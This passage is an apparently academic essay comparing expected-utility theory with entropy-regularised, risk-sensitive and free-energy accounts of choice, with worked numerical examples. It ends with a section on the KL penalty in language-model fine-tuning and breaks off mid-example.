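A higher certainty equivalent always means a higher expected utility, so an agent that ranks gambles by C_β satisfies all four axioms. For small β, the certainty equivalent is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so the agent seeks risk when β is positive and avoids it when β is negative.

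Suppose a fair coin pays 0 or 3, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25. It is worth 1.612 at β = 0.1, where the approximation gives 1.6125, and 1.388 at β = −0.1. Ortega and Braun (2011) print the expansion with a minus sign, which would make an agent with negative β seek variance, but their text correctly describes such an agent as cautious.

Exact conditioning on success scores gambles by C_β with β = 1, so it satisfies the axioms of expected utility even though it ranked a 10% chance of 3 above a sure 1.

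Exponential utility also suits planning one step at a time, because adding a sure amount to a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by the same amount. Rosas and colleagues note that no other family of utilities has this property. For an agent whose utility is the square root of its return, a fair coin flip for a reward of 0 or 4 is worth the same as a certain reward of 1. If the agent has already collected 5, the same flip is worth a certain 1.854. This agent has to keep track of its past rewards to plan correctly, while an agent with exponential utility can ignore them.

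### Two temperatures in one equation

Rosas and colleagues put both kinds of randomness into a single Bellman equation:

V(s) = C_{1/τ}[ r(s,a) + γ·C_β[V(s′)] ]

The outer certainty equivalent averages over actions drawn from the reference policy π0, and the inner one averages over next states. C becomes the ordinary average as its parameter goes to zero, the best possible value as the parameter goes to plus infinity, and the worst as it goes to minus infinity.

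The table applies the equation to a choice between a sure 1 and the coin that pays 0 or 3, with a uniform reference over the two actions.

| Case | τ | β | value of coin | chance of taking it | value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | → 0 | → 0 | 1.500 | 1 | 1.500 |
| Soft | 1 | → 0 | 1.500 | 0.622 | 1.281 |
| Risk-sensitive | → 0 | −1 | 0.645 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Robust | → 0 | → −∞ | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
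| Exact conditioning | 1 | 1 | 2.355 | 0.795 | 1.892 |

Ortega and Braun derived a similar nested formula in 2011 for one action followed by one observation. They separately limited how far the agent's action probabilities and its expectations about the environment could move from their defaults, which gives two temperatures. The agent treats the environment's move as if it were its own when β is positive, and treats the environment as an opponent with limited rationality when β is negative.

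The robust case no longer satisfies the axioms. An agent that considers only the worst possible outcome prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0, but is indifferent once we mix each with an equal chance of 0. Considering only the worst outcome is also a narrow form of robustness, because it covers every possible outcome, while designers of robust controllers usually specify a smaller set of transition probabilities and prepare for the worst of those.

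Discounting also matters in the risk-sensitive case. Rosas and colleagues write this case without a discount in their main text, and V is then exactly the certainty equivalent of the total return. This no longer holds with γ < 1 and a fixed β. Suppose the coin's prize arrives after two steps, with γ = 0.9 and β = −1. The equation gives the prize a value of 0.565 if the agent learns the result at the first step, and 0.522 if it learns at the second. The agent would give up reward to find out early, even though it cannot use the information. An agent with exponential utility of discounted return would value the prize at 0.609 in both cases, because the distribution of returns is the same. To match it, the designer has to multiply β by γ at every step.

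### A coin flip between equally good actions

Now suppose that an agent can choose action A or action B, both worth u for certain. If it is indifferent between them, the independence axiom fixes the value of a coin flip:

1. Mix A with B in equal parts, and mix B with B in equal parts.
2. Since A and B are equally good, independence makes the two mixtures equally good.
3. The second mixture is just B, so the coin flip is worth u.

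A maximum-entropy agent values the flip at u + τ log 2, because a fair coin has log 2 nats of entropy. It therefore strictly prefers to randomise. A KL-regularised agent with a uniform reference also strictly prefers to randomise, since it values the flip at u and either action alone at u − τ log 2.

If both actions lead to the same outcome, the conflict goes beyond the independence axiom. Choosing A, choosing B and flipping a coin then all produce the same lottery over outcomes, but the maximum-entropy agent prefers the flip. No ranking of outcome lotteries, linear or not, can represent this preference. The entropy term counts only randomness in the policy, so an agent that had to choose between flipping the coin itself and having a machine flip it would give up as much as τ log 2 of reward to flip it itself.

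Describing outcomes in more detail doesn't solve the problem. If the outcome includes which action the agent took, A and B may have different utilities, but the value of a mixture is still their average, so it never exceeds the better of the two. The outcome would also have to include the probabilities with which the agent chose, but then every policy would lead to its own outcomes and the axioms would no longer restrict how the agent ranks policies. Using entropy only as a training aid avoids the conflict, because the goal remains expected return.

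### One action with two labels

The entropy bonus also depends on how the designer labels the actions, as in the earlier example with a second "stay" button. If the designer splits A into two identical buttons, A1 and A2, a maximum-entropy agent chooses each of the three buttons a third of the time, so it does A twice as often as B. The value of the choice rises from u + τ log 2 to u + τ log 3.

Giving one action n labels has the same effect as adding τ log n to its utility. If an action with utility 0 has eight labels and an action with utility 2 has one, an agent with τ = 1 takes the worse action 52% of the time.

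As with the "stay" buttons, a fixed reference policy prevents this if it splits A's old probability between the two labels. This works only if the designer bases the reference on what the actions do, because a reference that is uniform over labels would again give A a probability of two thirds.

In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) change the bonus instead. In a deterministic environment, they replace −log π(a|s) with minus the logarithm of the total probability of all actions that lead to the same next state, which is equivalent to merging those actions. To find duplicates, their program learns to guess from two successive states which action the agent took, and treats actions as redundant if it cannot rule either of them out. It does not need to predict the next state.

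When the environment is random, the entropy of the next state is the sum of the randomness that remains once the action is known and the mutual information between the action and the next state. Baram and colleagues keep only the mutual information, because an agent trying to control its environment should not seek out noise. They report that this was effective in a grid of four rooms with several identical "right" actions, on Atari games and on simulated robots.

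Their bonus still depends on how states are described. If the environment records which of the two buttons the agent pressed, A1 and A2 lead to different states and count as different actions again. The agent also still prefers to randomise between equally good actions that lead to different states.

### Private tastes

One way to keep expected utility is to deny that the agent randomises. In a random utility model, each option has a known utility u(a) plus a private taste ε(a), which the agent knows and the observer does not. The agent always takes the option with the highest total. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) points out that economists commonly treat this as the standard model of a rational agent whose choices look random.

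If the tastes are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, the model gives exactly the maximum-entropy probabilities:

1. Under a Gumbel distribution, a taste is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x/τ)).
2. All the totals u(a) + ε(a) are below x with the product of these probabilities, which is exp(−exp(−x/τ)·Σ exp(u(a)/τ)).
3. The best total therefore has the same Gumbel distribution, shifted up by τ log Σ exp(u(a)/τ). Option a is the best with probability exp(u(a)/τ)/Σ exp(u/τ).

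In *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) credit the result to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley, whose proof appeared in a 1965 survey. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden built on it to develop a widely used method for analysing individual choices.

The bonus of τ log 2 for two equally good actions is then the average gain from taking whichever action suits the agent better at the moment, rather than choosing by coin flip.

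In 1987, John Rust extended the model to sequences of decisions in a study of when a bus company replaced its engines. If the agent draws new tastes at every step, and they average zero, its value function satisfies the soft Bellman equations. In this model, the maximum-entropy agent in the stay-or-exit problem stays because each further decision brings a new draw.

The model also explains the effect of labels, but the explanation shows its main weakness. Suppose someone likes driving and taking the bus equally, and does each half the time. If the bus company paints half its buses a different colour, the model adds a third independent taste and predicts that the person will take a bus two thirds of the time. Economists avoid this by letting tastes for similar options be correlated, as in the nested logit model, but the choice probabilities then no longer maximise expected utility plus ordinary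 entropy.

A less obvious difficulty arises when the options are gambles. Suppose option A's expected utility is 1 higher than option B's, so a maximum-entropy agent at τ = 1 chooses A 73.1% of the time. If each option is then mixed in equal parts with the same third lottery, the difference in expected utility falls to 0.5, and the agent chooses the mixture with A only 62.2% of the time. If the agent had instead drawn a utility function over outcomes at random and maximised its expectation, the figure would have stayed at 73.1%, because expected utility satisfies the independence axiom.

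*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes adding noise to each lottery's expected utility from drawing the utility function itself at random. Gumbel-distributed taste shocks reconcile entropy with expected utility only in the second case, where they apply to outcomes. In the first case they apply to the gambles on offer, and the agent's momentary preferences violate the independence axiom.

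The designer of an artificial agent can also check whether the tastes exist. A program can sample from a soft policy by adding Gumbel noise to each action's value and choosing the action with the largest total, but a larger noise term doesn't make an action better for anyone.

### Wanting to randomise

The alternative is to accept that the agent likes randomising and give up the independence axiom. Fudenberg and colleagues study agents that maximise

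Σ ( p(x)·u(x) − c(p(x)) )

where c is a convex function. Setting c(p) = τ·p log p gives the maximum-entropy objective. They call such objectives perturbed utility and prove that a consistency condition on choices characterises them. For example, if an agent chooses x more often than y from one menu, it must not choose y more often than x from another. The entropy version also requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be the same in every menu.

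*Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) notes that perturbed utility, with a sufficiently general cost function, includes every random utility model with additive tastes. We therefore cannot tell from choice frequencies alone whether an agent whose choices fit the entropy formula has changing tastes or wants to randomise.

Repeating a question without a pause gives better evidence, because tastes should have little time to change. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2019) review experiments in which people were asked the same question three times in a row and gave different answers, although they knew the question was the same. In another study, applicants to German universities submitted several rankings at once, knowing that only one, chosen at random, would count. Many submitted inconsistent rankings with no strategic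 reason to do so. Fudenberg and colleagues report that 29% of the subjects in one experiment paid to flip a coin. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) survey such evidence in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* and find that the desire to randomise is correlated across kinds of decision.

This evidence does not show that people value entropy. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' alternative explanation, people care only about the final lottery over outcomes but prefer some mixtures of lotteries to both of their parts. An expected-utility maximiser never has such a preference, so these people violate the independence axiom. They do not value randomness itself, though, and would not care whether they or a machine flipped a coin to make the choice.

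The two explanations make different predictions. Adding an option never makes a maximum-entropy agent more likely to choose one of the others, a property called regularity. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that their agent must violate regularity somewhere, unless it randomises only when indifferent. Suppose the agent prefers an equal mixture of gambles p and q to either alone, and a third gamble r is slightly worse than that mixture. When all three are available, it chooses p half the time and never chooses r. When only p and r are available, it can't mix p with q, so it nearly always chooses r. Adding q therefore makes it more likely to choose p. A maximum-entropy agent cannot behave this way, so hedging between lotteries does not justify the entropy bonus. Hedging also does not explain everything people do. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen find that most preference-based models, including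 those with convex preferences, cannot account for the mixing they observed.

The entropy term can instead apply to outcomes. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) studies such preferences over lotteries, in which the sign of one term determines whether the agent dislikes complicated lotteries or enjoys the process by which they resolve. Applying the term to outcomes makes action labels irrelevant, but the agent still violates independence, and splitting an outcome into two equally good ones changes the lottery's value.

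Treating the entropy bonus as real utility causes another problem when actions are continuous. If an investor chooses a portfolio uniformly from a range of width w, the entropy of that choice is log w, which grows without limit as w increases. *Merton's Problem with Recursive Perturbed Utility* (2026) finds that an investor with too little risk aversion is not deterred from randomising excessively. It therefore proposes a utility in which past randomisation reduces the benefit of randomising further.

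### Distrust of the model

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent derive a similar formula from caution. Their decision-maker has a model p of the environment but fears that it is wrong. For negative β, the Gibbs identity turns the certainty equivalent into a minimum over alternative models q:

C_β[R] = min over q of ( E_q[R] + KL(q‖p)/|β| )

An imaginary opponent chooses the odds but incurs a penalty for departing from the model. In the example of the coin that gives a reward of 0 or 3, with β = −1, the opponent lowers the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.047. The expected reward falls to 0.142, and adding the opponent's penalty of 0.502 gives 0.645, the value in the risk-sensitive row of the table. Economists call preferences of this form multiplier preferences, and Tomasz Strzalecki gave axioms for them in 2011.

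If all the uncertainty comes from the same source, an agent that doubts its model makes the same choices as one that trusts its model and has exponential utility, so both satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Their choices can differ when the agent doubts only some of the odds. For example, a cautious agent might value a bet on a thoroughly tested coin at 1.5 and the same bet on an unfamiliar coin at 0.645, even though its best guess is a 50% chance of winning either bet. No single utility function over payoffs can explain both values if the agent maximises expected utility with a probability of 0.5 for each coin.

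This justifies caution about the environment, but justifying a preference for randomising between actions requires the agent to doubt its own utilities. Fudenberg and colleagues imagine that Nature, an opponent related to the earlier adversary that changes rewards, adds a bonus to every option and tries to keep the agent's payoff low. Nature is penalised for making a bonus small. In the entropy case, Nature's best bonus for option x is −τ log p(x). If the agent always takes A, Nature gives A no bonus. If the agent flips a coin between A and B, each gets τ log 2, so randomising adds exactly the entropy term to the agent's payoff. Fudenberg and colleagues also interpret this as a wish to avoid regret, since the largest bonuses go to the options the agent rarely chooses.

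The explanation requires Nature to respond to the agent's probabilities but not to the action it draws. If Nature could set the bonuses after the coin landed, it would give the chosen action no bonus, and flipping would be worth no more than choosing A. If the agent had a fixed belief about the bonuses, its expected payoff would be linear in its probabilities, so some single action would be at least as good as any mixture.

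## Whether one distribution can be both forecast and goal

Surprisal is always relative to some distribution, and an agent can use one distribution for what it expects and another for what it wants. For example, someone with a toothache expects pain but wants it to stop. The most ambitious theories that replace reward with surprisal hold that a single distribution can represent both.

### The dark room

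An agent that only minimised the surprisal of its sensations should find a dark, silent room and stay there, which animals generally don't do. Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), through a dialogue between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Thornton imagines arriving at a football match and finding the players running around the edge of the pitch. He can reduce his surprise by deciding that it is an athletics meeting, but only because he already has a model of athletics. If agents may have whatever model they need, the theory is true by definition. If they have no model and only track how often each sensation occurs, they should all go to the dark room.

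Friston answers that surprisal depends on the model as well as the sensations. The entropy of sensations, H(s), is low in a dark room, but an organism minimises H(s|m), its average surprisal under its own model m. Cave animals expect darkness, but an animal that expects a rich environment finds the room surprising and leaves.

Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.04 and each of twelve daytime scenes 0.08. In a dark room, entropy is zero but surprisal is always −log 0.04 = 3.219. Outside, where the twelve scenes are equally common, entropy is 2.485 and average surprisal is 2.526, so the animal goes outside to minimise average surprisal.

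This works only while the model stays the same. Suppose instead that the animal updates the model by counting what it sees, starting with a count of one for darkness and two for each scene. After two moments in the dark, darkness has probability 3/27 and each scene 2/27. The surprisal is now 2.197 for staying and 2.603 for leaving, so the animal stays, and every further moment in the dark strengthens its preference for staying. A forecast should change with the evidence, but this animal leaves the room only if its expectation of daylight stays fixed.

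Friston and colleagues discuss slower processes, including evolution, that could keep such expectations in place. Friston accepts that his answer is a tautology, like the claim that surviving organisms are fit, and says the free-energy principle characterises living things and is not a mechanism. Clark finds the principle attractive but worries that it is compatible with too many ways of life to explain the details of human minds.

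Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, apply the objection to predictive processing, the theory that the mind's central aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. Hunger might not give a mind with that aim a reason to leave a dark room, because hunger there is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's point that he could lie there and correctly predict that he would get hungrier and then die.

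Friston answers by adding a prediction that the agent makes about itself, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms". Sun and Firestone agree that this would make the agent leave the room, but compare it to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such claims are either false or so flexible that they explain nothing. If the theory can explain giving to charity by saying that people predict they will do good deeds, no behaviour could count against it.

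Treating a forecast as a goal also leaves open why the agent acts at all. A thirsty person who predicts that they will drink can remove the prediction error by drinking or by dropping the prediction. The second option would be ruled out if the prediction could not be revised, but people do drop it when the water is unsafe or they are fasting.

### Optimistic and pessimistic predictions

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that some predictions are optimistic and have high precision, meaning that the agent is very confident in them. Expectations about blood glucose are innate, while others come from habit or other people. In a hunger striker, ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than bodily ones. A child's view of herself as a maths whiz is a goal, but it becomes more like a belief if she finds that she isn't very good and revises it.

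In the counting example, the number of observations the model starts with can represent precision. If it starts with 1,000 sightings of darkness and 2,000 of each scene, the animal needs more than 1,000 moments in the dark before it would rather stay. But the model then forecasts poorly. After 1,000 moments in a room that is always dark, it still gives darkness a probability of only 0.077.

Sun and Firestone respond in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* with a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip and a thermostat meet every bodily need. People would still want to leave it. A defender can add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but these count as optimistic only because the person wants to see friends and go hiking.

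Pessimistic predictions are harder to explain if one distribution is both forecast and goal. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash or ask friends to keep watch. If this person gives overdrinking a probability of 80%, its surprisal is 0.223 nats, compared with 1.609 nats for restraint, so minimising surprisal under that forecast would mean drinking too much.

Active inference avoids this result when it uses two distributions, as the formula for expected free energy does. The agent can use q(o|π) to forecast heavy drinking under its usual plan while its prior preference, p̃(o), favours restraint. It can then choose a plan that makes restraint more likely. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that the minimum of free energy depends on whether the agent has preferences, and that without them it is a model that fits the world. I think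 using two distributions answers the problem of pessimism, but it does so by restoring the distinction between belief and desire.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, offer another reply: leaving the room increases prediction error now but reduces it later, so an agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period will be curious. Sun and Firestone object that the reply gives no definite period. They add that people reread familiar poems, and that a terminally ill patient may take a long-awaited trip whose lessons will never improve later predictions. The reply also presents the information term as a natural result of the mathematics, although three of its authors, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, had disputed this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*

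### Agents that avoid surprise and agents that seek it

Engineers have built some agents that are rewarded for high surprisal and others that are rewarded for low surprisal. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewards low surprisal. It alternates between fitting a probability model to the states the agent has visited and changing the policy to reach states that are more probable under that model. The same learned distribution is therefore both forecast and goal.

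Without any task reward, their agents learned to play Tetris and Doom, keep a simulated humanoid from falling and escape enemies in a maze. These environments are unstable. In Tetris, for example, new pieces keep arriving, so a player has to clear rows to keep the board looking the same. In a calm environment, the same objective would give an agent no reason to act, which is the dark-room problem.

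Berseth and colleagues also report that adding the surprisal term to an ordinary reward speeds up learning. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) tests this combination in a simulation of energy pricing. Energy use was steadier than with PPO alone, and a weight of about 0.12 on the surprisal term worked best. The designers used the term as a tool, tuning its weight to improve the result.

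Curiosity-driven agents instead receive a reward for prediction error. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including Atari games. Many made good progress in the games. Prediction error is a useful guide there because dying often sends the player back to a familiar starting point, while progress leads to new scenes.

The weakness of this reward is the noisy-television problem. Suppose an agent can look at a blank wall, a puzzle with one fixed answer out of 16, or a television that shows one of 16 pictures at random:

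| | Surprisal at first | Surprisal after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle | 2.773 | 0 |
| Television | 2.773 | 2.773 |

The curious agent solves the puzzle, and once the puzzle is no longer surprising, it watches television forever. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let a curious agent change the channel, the agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly. An agent that minimises surprisal avoids the television, but if it is short-sighted it also never tries the puzzle. Rewarding the fall in surprisal, rather than surprisal itself, would give a reward of 2.773 for the puzzle and zero for the television.

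Whether it is better to reward or penalise surprisal depends on whether the environment has too little novelty or too much. Someone has to know what counts as success before choosing between them, so neither can replace a goal.

### Snacks, colours and surprise

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) asked 20 students, who had agreed not to eat for at least 3.5 hours, to make 300 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery offered one to four different snacks, each equally likely. At the end, the students received a snack from one randomly selected choice. The lotteries used only the middle six snacks from each student's ranking of 18, and in half the trials the two lotteries had similar expected utilities.

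In a regression on expected utility, risk and entropy, 16 of the 20 people tended to choose the lottery with higher entropy, meaning more snacks. The effect was statistically significant for 14 of them, while three people significantly preferred fewer snacks. In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of colours and then saw one colour from their chosen set. They also preferred more variety, although they won nothing.

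Schwartenbeck and colleagues then compared a model that maximises expected utility plus entropy with one that maximises expected utility alone. They scored each model with a penalty for extra parameters, and scores closer to zero are better. Precision here is the inverse of temperature.

| | Utility plus entropy | Utility alone |
|---|---|---|
| Precision estimated for each person | −4,680 | −4,957 |
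| Same precision setting for everyone | −5,171 | −5,167 |

When each person had their own precision setting, the entropy model fitted 15 of the 20 people better. One person accounted for 182 points of its 276-point advantage in total score. However, Schwartenbeck and colleagues also used a comparison less sensitive to outliers, which strongly favoured the same model. When everyone shared one precision setting, the advantage in total score disappeared.

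The experimenters also selected trials in which the entropy model gave one option a probability of at least 70% and the utility model gave it at most 55%. People chose that option in 75% of those trials. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters had fitted both models to the same choices.

The paper's title is also misleading in that the winning model minimises KL divergence, not expected surprisal. Minimising expected surprisal is the same as maximising utility, as in the three-option example. The experiment therefore tested whether people like varied outcomes, not whether they minimise surprisal. Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge the apparent paradox and describe the behaviour as keeping one's options open. But the participants could not choose among the snacks later, so the extra options gave them no flexibility.

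The chances were equal, so entropy was always the logarithm of the number of snacks, and people may instead like to see more items. Unequal chances would separate the two explanations. A lottery over four snacks at 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% has an entropy of 0.588 nats, less than the 0.693 nats of a lottery over two snacks at 50% each. Someone who likes all the snacks equally should choose the two-snack lottery if they value entropy and the four-snack lottery if they like to see more items.

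Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include an entropy bonus, but argue that in active inference the term is required, not added for convenience. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* describes surprise minimisation as an extension of utility maximisation.

In another model of human choice, surprise makes outcomes less valuable. *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Sumiya and Katahira, 2020) proposes that a prediction error lowers the value of an outcome according to the error's size, whether the outcome is better or worse than expected. If someone expects 0.5 from a coin that pays 0 or 1, the error is 0.5 either way. With a weight of 0.2 on surprise, the coin is worth 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the person would prefer a sure 0.45. This does not necessarily contradict the snack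 experiment, since people could dislike uncertainty about how much they will get but enjoy not knowing which of several similar snacks it will be.

In *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem*, people make two decisions at once and must work out how to assign credit for the outcomes. The model uses surprise to assign credit but still learns values for the actions. Evidence for such a model supports using surprise to measure how well a forecast fits, but not to replace value.

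### Utility and free energy as separate terms

Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *The utilitarian brain*, argue that no account based only on prediction error and uncertainty can explain human decisions. They reply to Friston's suggestion that valuable states are simply the ones an organism expects to occupy, and their examples separate the two:

- Doctors design cancer tests to avoid missing cases, even though most people tested are healthy. If a missed cancer is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to follow up any result that leaves a chance of cancer above about one in 1,000.
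- Students study for exams they expect to fail, and people have died for political causes they thought were hopeless.
- Someone who sees the outline of a large animal at night, perhaps a deer and perhaps a leopard, keeps away instead of finding out which it is.

Keeping prediction error low can also conflict with reducing uncertainty. A diner might have to choose between a restaurant that is reliably decent and a new one that is equally likely to be great or terrible. Trying the new one provides information, while returning to the familiar one keeps prediction error low. Hemmatian and colleagues argue that the choice depends on how much the diner values a great meal compared with a decent one.

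They propose an equation for the value of action a in situation s:

V(a|s) = α(s)·( E[U(y)] − U(s) ) − β(s)·KL( p(y|s,a) ‖ p(y|s) )

The first part is the expected gain in utility over the present situation. The second penalises the agent for moving the distribution of outcomes y away from what it was before the action. Experimenters would estimate the weights α and β in each context to see which part matters more. Hemmatian and colleagues leave the estimation methods and the experiments to later work.

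The Gibbs identity shows why an agent's choices alone would not be enough to tell whether it has utilities or only expectations. If utility depends only on the outcome, maximising V is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a single distribution proportional to p(y|s)·exp(αU(y)/β). Suppose a diner normally gets a great meal 10% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise, and a great meal has 3 more units of utility than an ordinary one. With α = β = 1, the diner behaves like someone with no utilities who expects a great meal 69% of the time. Asking for a forecast would distinguish the two, since the first diner would say 10%.

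The weights can also vary with the situation, which makes the equation very flexible. Requiring weights estimated in one context to predict behaviour in another would be a stronger test. The criticism applies only to theories that try to derive preferences from free energy. Hemmatian and colleagues exempt models that take a preference distribution as given, and consider them promising.

### Byrnes and Leventov

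Steven Byrnes makes a related criticism in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, a post on LessWrong. He likes the idea that the cortex predicts sensory input and learns from its errors. But he considers the free-energy principle true by definition for anything that maintains its body, and argues that it therefore cannot imply a specific claim such as "organisms learn a model of their environment". He imagines a simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment. The principle would apply to this organism, even though the organism would not need to learn.

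Byrnes gives the example of a lizard that moves to warm places when cold and to cool places when hot. One can say that its brain rewards it for changing its temperature, or that it "predicts" a constant temperature and acts to make the prediction true. Byrnes finds the first explanation more natural and thinks the second only adds confusion.

Byrnes also argues that prediction and action need different learning algorithms. The senses provide the correct answer when a prediction fails, but after a failed action, nothing reveals what would have worked. Separating the two also helps prevent wishful thinking. People don't keep opening their wallets expecting to find a wad of cash, and Byrnes attributes this to the brain updating its model of the world on sensory errors, not on reward.

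In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Roman Leventov answers that the principle is a general framework, useful for comparing very different kinds of agent. He sees no reason to treat reinforcement learning as the normal description of the lizard, because which algorithm better predicts its behaviour is an empirical question. He prefers active inference because it includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case. He also thinks it is useful to study both the separate algorithms and the system they form together.

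Leventov concedes, however, that he finds it more coherent to treat active inference as a theory inspired by the free-energy principle, with the agent's preferences as a starting assumption, than as one derived from it. Generality is also a mixed advantage, because if active inference includes reinforcement learning as a special case, a lizard that maximises reward fits both theories and is not evidence for one over the other.

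His main experimental evidence is DishBrain, a 2022 study in which Brett Kagan and colleagues connected neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong. The neurons received regular stimulation after hitting the ball and irregular stimulation after missing it. Kagan and colleagues report apparent learning within five minutes, which they did not see in control conditions. A commenter on Leventov's post thought the neurons played only very slightly better than the controls, and that the neurons might have some property that implements reinforcement learning. For example, irregular stimulation could act as a punishment. The study therefore suggests that predictability can guide learning, but not that it replaces reward.

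### Observations that could separate the accounts

Since any reward function can be rewritten as a preference distribution at a chosen temperature, no behaviour can refute the bare claim that an agent has some such distribution. Seth and colleagues accept something similar when they call the free-energy principle a framework and not a testable hypothesis. Experiments can test more specific claims, above all the claim that the agent's preferences are its forecasts. An experimenter would have to measure the forecasts separately, by asking for predictions or offering bets, and then change either the frequencies or the values:

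| Change | Forecast also serves as goal | Goal is separate |
|---|---|---|
| A painful outcome becomes common | agent comes to seek it | agent still avoids it |
| Agent eats its fill, and food is as common as before | agent seeks food as before | agent seeks less food |
| One of two equally good outcomes becomes more common | agent comes to prefer it | agent remains indifferent |

Everyday experience supports the last column in the first two rows. The third row is less clear, because people do form habits, as in Ortega and Stocker's puzzles. A defender of a single distribution can let the expectation of eating depend on hunger, but if the distribution changes with hunger in whatever way the behaviour requires, it is a reward function in different notation.

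These tests cannot distinguish a reward from a preference distribution that is already separate from the forecast. The two lead to different behaviour only if the objective also includes an entropy or information term. The snack lotteries with unequal chances would test for an entropy term, and offering someone the chance to pay to look at the irrelevant coin would test for an information term.

Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest another test. They say that once researchers have specified an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This claim is strong if researchers fix those expectations in advance, for example from physiology, but weak if they infer them from the behaviour they want to explain. Reward accounts that let the reward depend on the whole history likewise need to fix the reward in advance.

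A designer can also turn a forecast into a goal on purpose. One commenter on Byrnes's post proposes recording how people act in some area and what happens as a result, then training an agent to reproduce that distribution. To improve the results, the designer would shift the distribution of outcomes slightly while keeping the distribution of actions the same, so that the agent does nothing drastic. Byrnes likes the aim but expects it to be difficult, because many human actions, such as brainstorming, are invisible, and innovation means doing things the recorded distribution lacks.

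## What the KL penalty does in language-model training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and so to every possible text. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of writing, then often fine-tune it with reinforcement learning so that its answers earn more reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer. In both cases, many methods subtract a KL penalty for departing from the starting model.

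### One objective, three readings

Let π0 be the starting model. For a prompt x, the fine-tuned model π should give answers y that maximise

E_π[r(x,y)] − τ·KL(π(·|x)‖π0(·|x))

By the Gibbs identity, the best model is

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/τ)/Z(x)

Any other model π scores τ·KL(π‖π*) below the optimum π*, so maximising the objective means matching π*. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many to list, so training methods, including direct preference optimisation, only approximate π*.

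People explain the penalty in three ways:

- It is a leash. The reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the fine-tuned model near them. A perfect reward would need no penalty.
- It is part of a Bayesian update. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/τ) is the likelihood and π* is the posterior.
- It is part of the goal. Developers want to keep the starting model's fluency and variety, and would give up some reward for them even if the reward were perfect.

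Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without a penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward, even if the reward is perfect and the model explores thoroughly. They argue that nobody wants a language model that only ever produces one text, though they accept that someone who asks for a translation may care only about the best one. Researchers had already seen training on reward alone make models more repetitive and less fluent in tasks from translation to writing code.

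Korbak and colleagues also point to generative distributional control, which moves a model towards a target distribution without maximising reward and achieves results comparable to those of KL-regularised training. Because this method works, and reward maximisation without a target degenerates, they credit the success of KL-regularised training to the target.

This is a good argument for having a target distribution, but it doesn't determine which one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward for which the optimum is exactly a chosen mixture of two distributions. The implicit reward formula in direct preference optimisation gives such a reward for any target, provided that π0 assigns some probability to every output to which the target assigns some. The formula for π* therefore cannot show that a particular reward should count as evidence.

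The Bayesian reading usefully separates the choice of target distribution from the method used to reach it. A developer who wants no swear words can define the target as the starting model's distribution with every text that contains one removed. The developer can then approximate this target by fine-tuning the model or by discarding unwanted answers as the model generates them.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that average reward during RLHF grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. The Gibbs formula explains part of this. If the rewards of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimum at temperature τ raises the average by σ²/τ at a divergence of σ²/(2τ²). The gain is therefore σ·√(2·KL), so a divergence of 8 nats corresponds to a gain of four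 standard deviations. But this compares optima at different temperatures, whereas Bai and colleagues followed models during training.

### A reward for passing a test

Suppose the starting model solves a maths problem with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The optimum is then correct with probability

0.1·exp(1/τ)/(0.9 + 0.1·exp(1/τ))

Suppose also that there are two correct methods, a common one with probability 0.09 and a rare one with probability 0.01.

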